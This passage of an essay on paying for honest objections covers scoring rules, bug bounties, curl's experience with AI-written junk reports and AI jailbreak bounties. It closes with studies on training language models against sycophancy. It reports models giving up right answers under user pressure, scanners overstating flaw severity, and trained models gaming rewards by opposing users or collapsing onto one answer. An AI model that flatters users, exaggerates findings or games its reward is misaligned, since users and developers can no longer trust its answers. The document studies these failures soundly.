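| Judged by the truth, if the firm could know it | 14 | 8 | $1,000 |
| All counted as right | 16 | 6 | $1,300 |
| Left out | 3 | 6 | $0 |

If a firm counts every heeded objection as right, objectors get credit for preventing failures that might never have happened. This rewards them for being persuasive, even when the evidence is against them. If a supervisor heeds half of all objections regardless of merit, someone who objects to all 100 decisions makes $4,000. They would lose $2,000 if the firm knew how each decision would have turned out.

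Leaving out heeded objections is no better. The firm can then test only the objections the supervisor rejected, and a sensible supervisor mostly rejects weak ones. The good judge appears to be right 33 percent of the time instead of 64, and that figure falls as the supervisor gets better at recognising sound objections.

Scoring forecasts instead of yes-or-no objections doesn't solve the problem. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows why with the example of a company that is choosing between solar and wind energy and will pick whichever looks more likely to make a profit. The current forecasts put the chance of profit at two thirds for solar and 40 percent for wind. A subordinate agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a one in three chance.

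Suppose the company pays the subordinate $1,000 per Brier point for improving on the current forecast of whichever option it chooses. If the subordinate is honest, the company switches to wind, and the subordinate earns nothing for this valuable advice because they have not changed the forecast for wind. If they also claim that wind has no chance, the company stays with solar. Their lower forecast for solar is then scored and earns them $111 on average, so they profit by steering the company into the project they think is worse.

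### Giving every option a chance

Othman and Sandholm first analysed this problem formally in 2010 and showed that no scoring rule can guarantee honesty in such a market if the decision-maker always picks the option that looks best. Chen and colleagues found a solution in which the decision-maker chooses partly at random, so that every option has some chance of being picked, and divides the forecaster's score by the probability with which the chosen option was picked.

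Suppose the company now picks the option with the better forecast 90 percent of the time and the other option 10 percent of the time. It multiplies the score by 1.11 when it picks the option with the better forecast and by 10 when it picks the other.

| Report on wind | From solar | From wind | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (honest) | 10% × $1,111 = $111 | 90% × $0 = $0 | $111 |
| 0% (false) | 90% × $123 = $111 | 10% × −$1,600 = −$160 | −$49 |

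The subordinate now earns $111 for the honest forecast of solar, whichever option the company favours. If an option is a tenth as likely to be picked, its forecast counts ten times as much when it is picked, so the expected payment is the same as if the company had tried both options and scored both forecasts. Misrepresenting wind therefore only loses the subordinate money.

Chen and colleagues compare the decision-maker to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will neglect questions they know will never be marked. They do best to answer every question properly if any of them might be marked and those marked less often count for more.

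*Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, gives a short proof that every option needs some chance of being chosen. If the company will certainly not choose an option, two experts who disagree only about that option expect the same payment from any given report, so no payment can make each of them strictly prefer to tell the truth. This always holds with several experts, and exceptions are rare with a single expert. The company doesn't have to announce the exact chances in advance, as long as the experts believe no option is ruled out.

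The firm needs less randomness for ordinary objections. If it asks only whether the supervisor's plan will fail, it doesn't need a forecast of what happens after cancelling. Every plan must keep some chance of going ahead, but the firm never has to cancel one at random. In practice, it would follow most objections and choose a few at random to overrule.

### The cost of overruling by lot

Overruling sound objections means carrying out plans that will probably fail. The firm can overrule them less often, but then it has to multiply the payments by a larger factor. The table assumes that the firm would otherwise cancel all 22 plans the good judge objects to, 14 of which are flawed. The payments are for a forecast of a 64 percent chance of failure, scored at $1,000 per Brier point against the 20 percent base rate.

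| Chance that a plan goes ahead despite an objection | Flawed plans carried out | Payment if the plan fails | Payment if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 | $1,021 | −$739 |
| 10% | 1.4 | $5,104 | −$3,696 |
| 1% | 0.14 | $51,040 | −$36,960 |

The subordinate can expect about $194 from each forecast in every row, but at the bottom of the table that amount comes from a very small chance of a very large gain or loss. Chen and colleagues prove that the decision-maker's largest possible payment grows without limit as the chance approaches zero. Few employees could accept a possible loss of $36,960. If the firm let them keep the gains and excused the losses, they would have a reason to exaggerate.

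If a flawed plan costs $1 million, overruling one objection in ten costs about $1.4 million per 100 decisions, minus the firm's gains from the 0.8 sound plans it would otherwise have cancelled. That is far too much for most firms to pay for honest forecasts. The method is better suited to choices where the options look about equally good and mistakes cost little, such as which of two web pages to show customers.

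Using the lottery would be wrong where other people bear the harm. A hospital shouldn't carry out an operation that its reviewers consider dangerous in order to keep their forecasts honest. Medical trials also assign treatments at random, but normally when doctors are unsure which is better and the patients have agreed. An organisation using the lottery in a case like this would be acting against advice it believed.

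Supervisors may also refuse to carry out a plan the lottery selects if everyone now expects it to fail. Once subordinates realise that such a plan has no chance of going ahead, they lose the incentive to be honest.

### Rewards without a lottery

Chen and colleagues also describe a method that needs no randomness. The company asks one expert only for a recommendation and pays according to how well the chosen option turns out. If the subordinate receives $300 when the project makes a profit, they earn an average of $120 by recommending wind and $100 by recommending solar. The subordinate therefore gives honest advice and benefits when the company takes it. But someone who simply endorses the supervisor's choice of solar earns only $20 less on average, and the company doesn't learn how likely either project is to succeed.

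Another correction addresses the forecaster's incentive to steer a firm towards predictable options. Under the ordinary Brier score, even an honest forecaster can expect a penalty of 0.25 on an option with a 50 percent chance of success, but only 0.09 on one with a 90 percent chance. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) proposes subtracting an estimate of this unavoidable penalty. An honest forecaster then expects a penalty of zero on every option, so has no reason to favor any of them. The firm needs a good estimate of how unpredictable each option is, perhaps from similar past decisions. False forecasts about options the firm doesn't choose still go unpenalized, because nobody sees how those options would have turned out.

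### Pilots and independent panels

A pilot can provide a real outcome for much less money than carrying out the whole plan. Subordinates forecast how the pilot would turn out before the supervisor decides. The firm then runs pilots for a random tenth of the cancelled plans and multiplies the scores by ten. If a pilot costs $50,000, this costs about $110,000 per 100 decisions in the running example, compared with the $1.4 million for flawed plans under the lottery.

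The firm has to randomly choose which plans to pilot. If the supervisor picks them, subordinates may again slant their forecasts to influence which ones the firm tests. Subordinates also have to forecast the pilot's result rather than the full plan's, because a plan that works in one shop may fail in a hundred.

Where a pilot is impossible, the firm can ask an independent panel to judge whether the cancelled plan was flawed, much as bounty programmes use arbiters to decide which reported faults are real. Suppose the panel is as reliable as the auditors in the earlier example, who recognise 90 percent of wrong decisions and wrongly fault 5 percent of right ones. The panel will uphold about 13 of the good judge's 22 objections. With a $100 reward and a $50 penalty, the judge earns about $850, close to the $1,000 they would earn if the firm knew which decisions were wrong, while someone who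 objects to everything loses about $1,700.

The panel shouldn't know who objected or what the supervisor decided, since members who know that the firm cancelled a plan may assume it had good reason to. The firm can test the panel by including some plans that went ahead and comparing the panel's scores with what happened. Even so, subordinates have a reason to predict the panel's opinion instead of the truth. If the panel shares the supervisor's assumptions, they will again gain by agreeing with the supervisor.

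The wording of the question matters too. Karger and colleagues warn against asking what will happen if a policy is adopted, because the answer depends partly on why it would be adopted. A government is more likely to order people to wear masks when an epidemic is severe, so forecasters may predict more deaths with a mask order than without one, even if they think masks save lives. Similarly, a supervisor who goes ahead despite an objection may have found new evidence in the plan's favour. A panel should instead estimate what would have happened if the firm had carried out the plan immediately, with everything else unchanged.

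## Paying red teams and appointed critics

An independent panel can judge objections, but someone has to raise them first, and many organisations appoint critics to do so. A devil's advocate argues against a plan in a meeting, and a red team searches a plan or system for faults. Other organisations run bounty programmes, which pay any outsider who reports a real fault. These critics don't need courage to object, because they are appointed or paid to do it, but that may also give them a reason to find fault with everything.

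### Devil's advocates and real dissenters

A devil's advocate objects whether or not the plan is sound, so a supervisor can learn about the plan only from the arguments, not from the fact that someone objected. People seem to respond to those arguments differently when they know the critic is playing a part.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth compared sincere critics with appointed ones who made the same arguments. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants discussed how much compensation to award in a legal case. The experimenters had scripted the other members' arguments. Two members agreed with the participant that the award should be low. In some groups, a third member argued for a high award, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. Participants then listed their thoughts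 about the case. The devil's advocate mostly led them to think of more support for the view they already held.

A follow-up, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), compared a sincere dissenter with three devil's advocates by counting the solutions that people proposed and rating their quality. One devil's advocate was known to agree with the assigned position, one was known to disagree, and nobody knew the third's real opinion. The sincere dissenter did better than all three. Nemeth told Behavioral Scientist, in *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending. That doesn't fully explain the result, because one of the devil's advocates was known to believe what they were saying. Being assigned the role may itself make a critic easier to dismiss.

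Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, studied 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups all three members had privately preferred the same option, and in others one had disagreed with the other two. The researchers also had some groups use a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported the option they already favoured.

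These experiments compare appointed critics with real dissenters, but appointed critics look better when compared with no dissent at all. In 1986 Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan found that groups with a devil's advocate made better recommendations than groups that sought consensus, although the consensus groups were happier with their decisions. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis also found that people made better decisions with a devil's advocate than with an expert's recommendation alone.

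In dialectical inquiry, another form of organised dissent, critics defend a rival plan built on opposite assumptions. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions than groups using dialectical inquiry but took longer. Schweiger and colleagues had found dialectical inquiry better for assumptions, so neither method has a clear advantage.

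On this evidence, a firm should use a real dissenter if it has one. Sealed forecasts will show who doubted the plan. If nobody did, an appointed critic is probably better than none.

### What each kind of payment encourages

Suppose a firm hires a critic to review the 100 decisions in the running example. The good judge makes 22 objections, of which 14 are right. Suppose also that the good judge calls 4 of the 22 faults serious, while a critic who objects to everything calls all 100 serious. The table compares what the two would be paid under four contracts.

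| Contract | Good judge | Objects to everything |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee of $1,200 | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| $50 per finding | $1,100 | $5,000 |
| $50 per minor finding, $300 per serious one, as labelled by the critic | $2,100 | $30,000 |
| $100 per finding that an arbiter accepts | $1,400 | $2,000 |

A fixed fee gives critics no reason to invent faults or to look hard for real ones. Someone who approved all 100 decisions unread would earn the same $1,200. Paying per finding encourages critics to pad their lists or report one fault as three. Paying more for severe faults directs their effort towards the faults that matter most, but tempts them to exaggerate how severe a fault is.

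An arbiter stops critics from earning money on false findings. But if rejected findings carry no penalty, critics still have a financial incentive to submit everything, and the arbiter might have to read 100 claims to find 20 real faults.

Paying more for severe flaws can work well if the firm decides what counts as severe. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) studies Google's rewards for reporting security flaws. In July 2024 Google raised these rewards, by up to 200 percent for the most serious flaws, and then received more high-value reports. Some came from experienced researchers who had shifted their attention, and others from skilled newcomers.

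Public programmes also receive many worthless reports. According to Trail of Bits' *On Bounties and Boffins* (2019), only 4 to 5 percent of reports to the public programmes of Google, Facebook and GitHub qualified for payment. By contrast, 86 percent of the 9,942 published reports from the bounty platform HackerOne in *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025) were valid. This share is probably higher because companies seldom publish the reports they reject, so published reports are a poor guide to how much junk a firm will receive.

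### The curl bounty

The best-documented recent case is curl, a free program for transferring data that has perhaps 30 billion installations. Its maintainers launched a bug bounty on HackerOne in 2019. Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and still leads its development, reports in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that the bounty paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed security flaws, or about $1,150 each.

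For years, a little over 15 percent of the reports identified real flaws. In 2025 the share fell below 5 percent, largely because people were submitting AI-written reports of flaws that didn't exist. The maintainers went from reading six or seven reports for each real flaw to reading more than 20. Stenberg wrote on December 20, 2025, that 12 reports had arrived through HackerOne in one week and none was valid.

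The maintainers first tried milder remedies, which Stenberg described in a talk covered by the news site LWN. They asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. They banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little.

At the end of January 2026 the maintainers stopped paying for reports and moved the programme from HackerOne to GitHub. Fewer reports arrived, though Stenberg wrote on February 12, 2026 that some were still AI-written junk. The end of payments may not explain the whole drop, because the platform changed at the same time. Stenberg also cited HackerOne figures showing that comparable projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, saw no meaningful rise in reports.

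GitHub's reporting system did not suit the project, so the maintainers returned to HackerOne in March, still without rewards. The share of correct reports recovered to about 15 or 16 percent, according to a summary of Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). Nearly all the reports still involved AI, but most were now very good, and maintainers of many other projects told Stenberg they had noticed the same change. Asked what curl had done differently, Stenberg, posting as bagder (2026), replied that the project had changed nothing and that the tools had changed.

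Ending the bounty therefore doesn't explain the improvement, and it kept the number of reports down only briefly. On April 18, 2026, Stenberg wrote that a report was arriving every 20 hours on average. In May, he wrote in *The pressure* that the rate was twice that of 2025.

People who report flaws can earn recognition as well as money. A confirmed flaw receives a public identifier, called a CVE, which the finder can cite as an achievement. Ayala, Ngo and Garcia (2024), in *A Deep Dive Into How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review...*, surveyed and interviewed maintainers who had used another bounty platform, huntr. The maintainers' worst problems included reporters who cared mainly about money or CVEs, and pressure to review reports.

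The curl maintainers refused all security reports in July 2026 to get some rest. Since October 26, curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* has required people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, where others can help assess and fix them. Only more serious flaws stay private. In November, Stenberg wrote that junk reports had practically disappeared since the spring and that the problem was now the number of good ones.

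These good reports still tend to overstate how serious a problem is. In November, as Stenberg describes in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, an Anthropic service that scans open-source software with AI sent curl 45 reports of security flaws. The maintainers confirmed 5, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and judged that 3 weren't bugs and 1 was completely wrong. So 41 reports identified a real problem, but 36 of them overstated it, even though curl no longer paid for findings. The maintainers had also recently raised their standard for what counts as a security flaw, which lowered the share they confirmed.

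Ignoring AI-written reports would have been a mistake. In September an Anthropic researcher using the same scanner reported one of curl's worst flaws in years, and the maintainers released their next version two weeks early to fix it.

### Bounties for AI models

AI developers also pay outsiders who can get a model to break its safety rules, and have tended to offer large rewards for a few clearly defined results. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person who could use a single method to get its ChatGPT agent to answer all ten questions on biological and chemical dangers. It offered $10,000 to the first team that got all ten answers using several methods, and could give smaller awards for partial success. Participants had to apply or be invited. The same year, Anthropic ran an invitation-only programme that paid up to $25,000 for a verified method that worked across many forbidden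 questions.

A rule like this leaves critics little room to pad their findings, because getting nine answers out of ten doesn't earn the main prize. However, someone who finds a real but narrower weakness can't count on being paid and may not bother to report it. Paying only the first finder also gives people little reason to start if they expect someone else to finish first.

### Paying for errors in published research

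The ERROR project, based at the University of Bern, pays reviewers to check influential psychology papers. According to Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors*, published in August 2024, a reviewer receives up to 1,000 Swiss francs for checking a paper, plus a bonus of up to 2,500 francs that depends on how serious any errors are. The paper's authors receive 250 francs for cooperating and another 250 if the reviewer finds only minor errors or none.

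With the fixed fee, a reviewer who carefully checks a sound paper still gets paid. Malte Elson, who leads the project, writes in *The ERROR project* that the organisers expect most published research to contain at least some errors, and want to make it normal to check for them and admit them. The authors' bonus may make them more willing to take part, but it also gives them a reason to dispute whether an error is serious.

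ERROR needs the authors' permission because only they can supply the data and code. By August 2024 it had permission for 17 of the 134 papers it had selected. Some of the other authors no longer had their data or couldn't legally share it, but most didn't reply. Authors who are confident in their work are probably more likely to agree, so the project may underestimate how common errors are.

In the first review, the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack found only minor errors in a 2018 paper by Jan Wessel. The journal's editor decided the paper didn't need a correction, according to The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders*. Wessel then ran a simulation and estimated a 96 percent chance that the review had missed at least one error in the data.

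In 2020, Daniël Lakens, Nicholas Coles and colleagues tried a similar combination on a study still in progress. Five scientists each received $200 to criticise it, plus $100 for every problem they found that a neutral arbiter judged critical. Criticism is most useful at this stage because the researchers can still fix what the critics find.

The *Peer Review Program Guidelines* of ResearchHub, an online platform for scientific papers, limit payment to the two reviews of each paper that the platform's editors judge best. Reviewers therefore compete for payment, and may exaggerate a paper's faults if they think harsh criticism impresses the editors.

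### How a deposit changes the profit

Bounty programmes normally have no penalty for failed objections. A programme can add one, and so discourage weak reports, by requiring a deposit that it refunds only if it accepts the report.

Suppose the bounty is B, a report has a probability p of being accepted, and preparing it costs c in time and effort. Without a deposit, the reporter's expected profit is pB − c. With a deposit D, it is

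pB − c − (1 − p)D.

A weak report might have a 5 percent chance of earning a $1,000 bounty. If making it convincing takes $100 worth of work, submitting it loses $50 on average. If an AI model cuts that cost to $5, submitting it earns $45 on average, and someone who sends 100 such reports can expect to make $4,500. The work required used to discourage weak reports, which may be why curl's bounty worked well for years before the quality of its reports fell.

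The table shows how a deposit affects this weak report and two serious ones that each take $200 worth of work. One serious report is from an honest newcomer and has a 30 percent chance of success, and the other is from an expert and has a 60 percent chance.

| Deposit | Weak report | Newcomer | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | +$45 | +$100 | +$400 |
| $25 | +$21 | +$83 | +$390 |
| $50 | −$3 | +$65 | +$380 |
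| $100 | −$50 | +$30 | +$360 |
| $200 | −$145 | −$40 | +$320 |

The weak report stops being profitable at a deposit of

(pB − c) / (1 − p),

or about $47 here. The newcomer would give up at about $143, so the programme has a fairly wide range to choose from. A filing fee that it never returned would also stop the weak report, at $45, but would cost the expert the full $45 each time. A $47 deposit costs the expert only about $19 on average.

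The deposit must be larger if the arbiter makes mistakes. Suppose the arbiter accepts 90 percent of valid reports but also 5 percent of invalid ones. The weak report's chance of being accepted rises from 5 percent to about 9, and the deposit needed to make it unprofitable doubles to about $96.

The programme also has to decide which failures should cost someone a deposit. Suppose curl had required a $50 deposit from Anthropic for each of the 45 reports from Anthropic's scanner. Anthropic would have lost $2,000 if curl returned deposits only for confirmed security flaws, but $200 if it also returned them for ordinary bugs. The second rule is better for a project that wants to hear about bugs, but it does little to stop reporters from exaggerating a bug's importance.

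Stenberg considered charging for reports but decided against it for the time being. International payments are complicated, and refund disputes would create more work. Some people with real findings might also be unable or unwilling to pay. A firm can avoid most of these problems with its own employees by deducting penalties from a fixed fee.

### Submission limits and reputation

A limit on the number of reports encourages people to submit their best ones without forcing anyone to object, as a target for dissent can. Suppose someone has 2 findings that are each 60 percent likely to be right and 18 that are each 5 percent likely. Without a limit, they submit all 20, and an average of 2.1 prove right. With a limit of 2 a month, they submit the strongest 2, and an average of 1.2 prove right. The maintainers read a tenth as many reports and still learn of more than half of the real faults.

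Someone can avoid the limit by opening several accounts, and a person who has used up their allowance may then find a serious fault they can't report. Stenberg wanted a reporting system that could impose both a limit and a minimum account age, which would make new accounts less useful. An exception for urgent faults would help with the second problem, but the programme would need to penalise false alarms to stop people from calling everything urgent.

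Programmes can also restrict reporting to people with a good record. Trail of Bits describes the case for inviting only proven experts, which is that a small number of people find most of the important flaws. But Stenberg notes that most reports to a project like curl come from people who have never reported to it before. A strict reputation rule would shut them out, including any who had found something serious. A less drastic option is to ask newcomers for a deposit and waive it after their first accepted report.

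### Choosing an arbiter

An organisation that pays critics to find faults usually also decides which faults count. It saves money by rejecting findings, and its staff may dislike admitting their mistakes. Critics who expect unfair treatment will stop looking for faults, or exaggerate them to be heard. An arbiter with no stake in the plan should therefore judge the findings, and should receive the same pay whether they accept or reject them.

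Hiding the critic's name from the arbiter would help too. *From Reviewers’ Lens* found that reporters with better reputations tended to get more favourable decisions in borderline cases. Some of this may be reasonable, since a good record is evidence. But if reputation helps reports get accepted, and accepted reports improve reputation, the effect of early luck can last a long time.

Critics can have a right of appeal even without a hired arbiter. The curl maintainers assign their own CVEs, but Stenberg points out that a reporter can appeal to the wider CVE programme if the maintainers ignore a real flaw. The maintainers also publish the reports they reject, so outsiders can check whether the rejections were fair.

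### Planting faults

A firm can test how good a critic is by mixing clean items and items with planted faults into the critic's normal work. Because the firm already knows which of these items are faulty, it can score the critic without waiting for events to reveal the answers. The clean items are essential because a critic who objects to everything would get a perfect score if every test item were faulty.

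The firm measures the share h of faulty items that the critic flags and the share f of clean items that the critic flags. It could then pay the critic $1,000 × (h − f). A critic who flags every item or none earns nothing. The good judge, who flags 70 percent of faulty items and 10 percent of clean ones, earns $600 on average.

With 50 faulty and 50 clean items, each correct flag adds $20 and each mistaken one subtracts $20, so critics earn the most by flagging the items they think are more likely faulty than clean. If only 20 of the 100 items are faulty, a correct flag adds $50 and a mistaken one costs $12.50, so critics gain on average by flagging any item with more than a 20 percent chance of being faulty. In general, this payment rewards critics for flagging items they think are more likely than average to be faulty.

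Small tests are unreliable. Chance typically moves the good judge's payment by about $77 in either direction with 50 items of each kind, and by about $173 with 10 of each.

Planted faults may also be easier to spot than real ones, especially if the same person writes them all. A better test uses real mistakes that the firm has already found and corrected, put back into copies of the original documents. Critics shouldn't be able to tell which items are tests, or they may work hard only on those.

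Clean items are harder to obtain than they seem. If Wessel's estimate is right, even a paper that an expert has checked can contain an error. When a critic flags a supposedly clean item, the firm should therefore ask an arbiter to review the flag before counting it as a false alarm.

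## Training AI models to disagree when they should

AI developers can also plant mistakes, by writing conversations in which a user makes a false claim and rewarding the model for correcting it. Training then makes such corrections more likely. But the reward depends only on the model's answers, so training can also strengthen any habit that happens to produce the right answers in those conversations.

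### What a model may learn instead

The model may learn to oppose every user. Suppose it answers yes-or-no questions after hearing the user's opinion and earns a point for each right answer. Using only its own knowledge, it would be right 80 percent of the time. The table shows how often three policies earn the point.

| Users wrong in the training data | Always agrees | Uses its own knowledge | Always opposes |
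|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| 50% | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 10% | 80% | 90% |
| 100% | 0% | 80% | 100% |

If every user in the training data is wrong, a model earns more reward by always disagreeing than by using its own knowledge. In general, always disagreeing earns more when the users' error rate is higher than the model's accuracy. After release, users may be wrong only 20 percent of the time, and a model that still always disagrees will then be right only 20 percent of the time.

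If the user's opinion is wrong in 50 percent of training examples, it gives no clue to the answer, so neither agreeing nor disagreeing by default helps the model. Training at that rate carries a different risk, which is that the model may learn to ignore users' opinions even on subjects they know better than it does.

A model may also learn never to change its answer. Suppose the developer rewards it for keeping a correct answer when a user objects without giving a reason. A model that refuses every correction earns the full reward, but it will also refuse when a user has found a real mistake. Unlike a model that opposes every user, it can still agree with a user who is right from the start.

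### Resisting pressure and accepting evidence

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training a model to resist pressure makes it worse at learning from evidence. The study used four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and four sets of questions.

When a model's first answer was right, the user suggested a wrong one and asked whether the model was sure. When the first answer was wrong, the model received a note supporting the right one. Correcting the answer is then warranted updating, a change of mind for good reason. The note came either as a reference or as the user's own opinion, beginning "I think". Before any training, the models did both things often:

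| Model | Gave up right answers under pressure | Corrected wrong answers after a reference note | Corrected them after the same note as the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

The researchers then trained the models with direct preference optimisation, which takes a better and a worse reply to the same message and makes the better one relatively more likely. In one version the better replies kept a right answer under pressure, in another they accepted a correction backed by evidence, and a joint version used both kinds of example. For Llama-3.1-8B, the changes in percentage points on new questions were:

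| Questions | Training | Gave in to pressure | Corrected after reference note | Corrected after user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | Pressure only | −26.6 | +0.1 | −3.0 |
| | Joint | −20.8 | +11.9 | +11.9 |
| Lesser-known facts (PopQA) | Pressure only | −41.9 | +9.6 | +11.3 |
| | Joint | −46.9 | +13.5 | +20.1 |
| True-or-false claims (EX-FEVER) | Pressure only | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
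| | Joint | −26.4 | +0.9 | +9.7 |
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | Pressure only | −25.9 | −18.3 | −53.2 |
| | Joint | +11.1 | +7.3 | −0.2 |

Pressure training had its worst result on the true-or-false claims, where the model gave in 33 percentage points less often but corrected itself 49 to 54 points less often. On an earlier sample of these questions, the untrained model corrected about 80 percent of its wrong answers after a reference note. If it started near that level on the new questions, it corrected about 26 percent after training. The trained model still gave up more than half of its right answers under pressure.

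Corrections fell by similar amounts whether the note came as a reference or as the user's opinion, which suggests that the model had learned to keep its answers. The algebra results look more like opposition to the user. The algebra note was a worked solution that the model could check, yet corrections fell by 18 points when it came as a reference and by 53 when it came as the user's opinion. The pressure messages also began with "I think", so the model may have learned to resist any message that started that way.

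But pressure training improved both behaviours on the lesser-known facts, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. Across all the models and question sets, pressure training reduced yielding in 12 of 16 cases, but at least one correction rate fell in 9 of those 12. Training only on evidence improved correction in 13 cases but increased yielding in 7 of them.

These counts make the problem look somewhat larger than it is, because Ma and colleagues include declines of any size. In one of the 9 cases, yielding fell by 28 points, corrections after reference notes rose by 5, and corrections after the user's opinion fell by 1. The misconceptions test had only 120 questions, so one or two answers could produce a change that small. The loss on the true-or-false claims is far too large to explain this way.

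### Joint training and failed runs

Joint training did better than pressure training alone. It reduced yielding and improved at least one correction rate in 10 of the 16 cases. On the true-or-false claims, Llama-3.1-8B no longer lost any of its ability to correct itself, and both of its correction rates rose slightly or moderately. But in 7 cases one measure improved while another got worse. For example, Llama-3.1-8B gave up right answers to algebra problems more often.

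The joint examples combined the two existing sets, which for Llama-3.1-8B were 336 examples of resisting pressure and 875 of accepting evidence. A different balance might give better results, and a developer could measure both behaviours during training and adjust the balance accordingly.

Some training runs worsened the behavior they were meant to improve. Pressure training made Qwen3-8B give in more often on all four sets of questions, by 4.5 to 17.4 points. This model had given in least before training, so it had the least room to improve. When the researchers instead trained it only on the better replies, without the worse ones for comparison, it gave in less often on three of the four sets. The failure may therefore come from the training method rather than the aim. Evidence training also backfired in three cases, including Gemma-3-4B on the true-or-false claims, where both correction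 rates fell by about 10 points.

The tests also have a gap. The notes always supported the right answer, so a model that believed any note would have corrected every mistake. Users who offered no evidence were always wrong, so a model that opposed them all would have looked perfectly resistant to pressure. A developer who trained a model to pass these tests could therefore make it trust documents too much and people too little.

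### Why the two behaviours are hard to separate

To look for an explanation inside the models, Ma and colleagues ranked neurons, the computing units of a network, once by how much each contributed to the effect of pressure and once by how much it contributed to the effect of evidence. The top 50 neurons in the two rankings overlapped by 38 to 90 percent, depending on the model and the questions. The overlap expected by chance is less than 0.03 percent.

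They also compared the directions in which pressure and evidence shift a model's internal activity. The average similarity ranged from 0.40 to 0.84, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. If the model uses many of the same mechanisms to respond to both, training that weakens one response will tend to weaken the other.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. For both behaviours, the researchers compared a conversation with a follow-up message to one without, so some of the overlap may come from processing a second message, whatever it contains.

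Developers can also steer a model by adding a direction to its activity, or subtracting one, while it answers. Ma and colleagues tried 36 ways of steering the models on the misconceptions questions. Only 5 improved both correction rates without increasing yielding. Removing what the two directions had in common raised the number to 10. The gains were modest and varied by model, so steering doesn't yet reliably separate the behaviours.

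### The truth serum as a training reward

All these methods need someone to know the right answers. Mytsyk and colleagues instead trained models with the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that are more common than predicted.

The main experiment used SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, and 800 true-or-false questions, each preceded by a user's opinion. The model generated 64 replies to each question, each containing an answer and a prediction of what percentage of people would say "true". The truth serum scored the replies against one another, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely.

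To test the result, the researchers asked the model 100 new questions, once with the user's opinion and once without it to get the model's blind judgment. Adding the opinion changed the model's answer on 23 percent of questions before training and 4 percent afterwards. Accuracy with the opinion rose from 80 to 93 percent, while accuracy without it fell by an insignificant 2 points.

They also tried rewarding only part of the score. The table shows the changes, in percentage points, under an ordinary prompt that didn't ask for a prediction.

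| Reward | Answers changed by user's opinion | Accuracy with user's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Full truth serum | −19.0 | +13 |
| Only the part for the answer | +24.5 | −29 |
| Only the part for the prediction | −13.6 | +11 |
| Right answers, from an answer key | −18.0 | +17 |

Rewarding only the answer part made the model collapse onto a single answer. Under the prompt from training, accuracy fell by 25 points. The user's opinion also changed the model's answer 24 points less often, but this doesn't show that the training worked, because a model that says "true" to everything never changes its answer under pressure. This reward did nothing to keep the predictions accurate, so a single answer could spread through the replies and remain more common than predicted.

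The prediction part of the score worked surprisingly well by itself, even though it doesn't depend on which answer the reply gives. Mytsyk and colleagues can't explain this, but they suggest that the prompt may have helped by telling the model that it would be rewarded for an answer more common than expected.

Two other versions of the truth serum did not significantly reduce sycophancy, although they have stronger guarantees of honesty in small groups. A third, which also gives larger rewards for rarer answers, did. The researchers conjecture that this extra reward reduces sycophancy. If so, a developer should use it carefully, since minority rewards can also give people an incentive to oppose any majority they can predict. Each version was trained only once, so these comparisons are only suggestive.

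### Weak gains on other models

The truth serum did much less for the other models. On the true-or-false questions with the ordinary prompt, the share of answers changed by users' opinions rose after training by 0.7 to 3 percentage points for Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B. Qwen3-4B had little room to improve because its share began at only 10 percent. The share fell by 9 points for Phi-3-mini, but only after the researchers chose an earlier version by hand, because the later one gave the same answer with and without the user's opinion.

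Results were better in longer conversations, where users repeated their objections over five turns. All five models held their position longer on average after training, and the improvement was significant for three. But a model that never varied its answer would also score high in two of the three kinds of conversation. Only the third kind, in which the right option differed between questions, could show whether a model was doing this.

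On SmolLM3-3B, ordinary training on examples with known answers also used only about one eightieth of the computation, and it reduced the share of changed answers to 1 percent. The truth serum therefore makes most sense when nobody can supply the answers, but it encourages a model to report what it already believes, even when that is false.

### Were the users ever right?

The user is wrong in all six examples that Mytsyk and colleagues print from their true-or-false dataset. One user thinks seven eighths minus three eighths is five eighths, and another thinks Yangon is the capital of Myanmar. The researchers call these statements "sycophancy-inducing", which also suggests that they wrote them to mislead.

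If the other users are wrong too, the test can't distinguish an honest model from a contrarian one. Suppose a model knows the answers to 95 percent of the questions but contradicts any user who voices an opinion. Since the users are wrong, it is right whenever one voices an opinion, and its answer changes only on the 5 percent of questions it would otherwise have gotten wrong. These results are about as good as the trained model's 93 percent accuracy and 4 percent of changed answers, but the contrarian would always be wrong if the users were correct.

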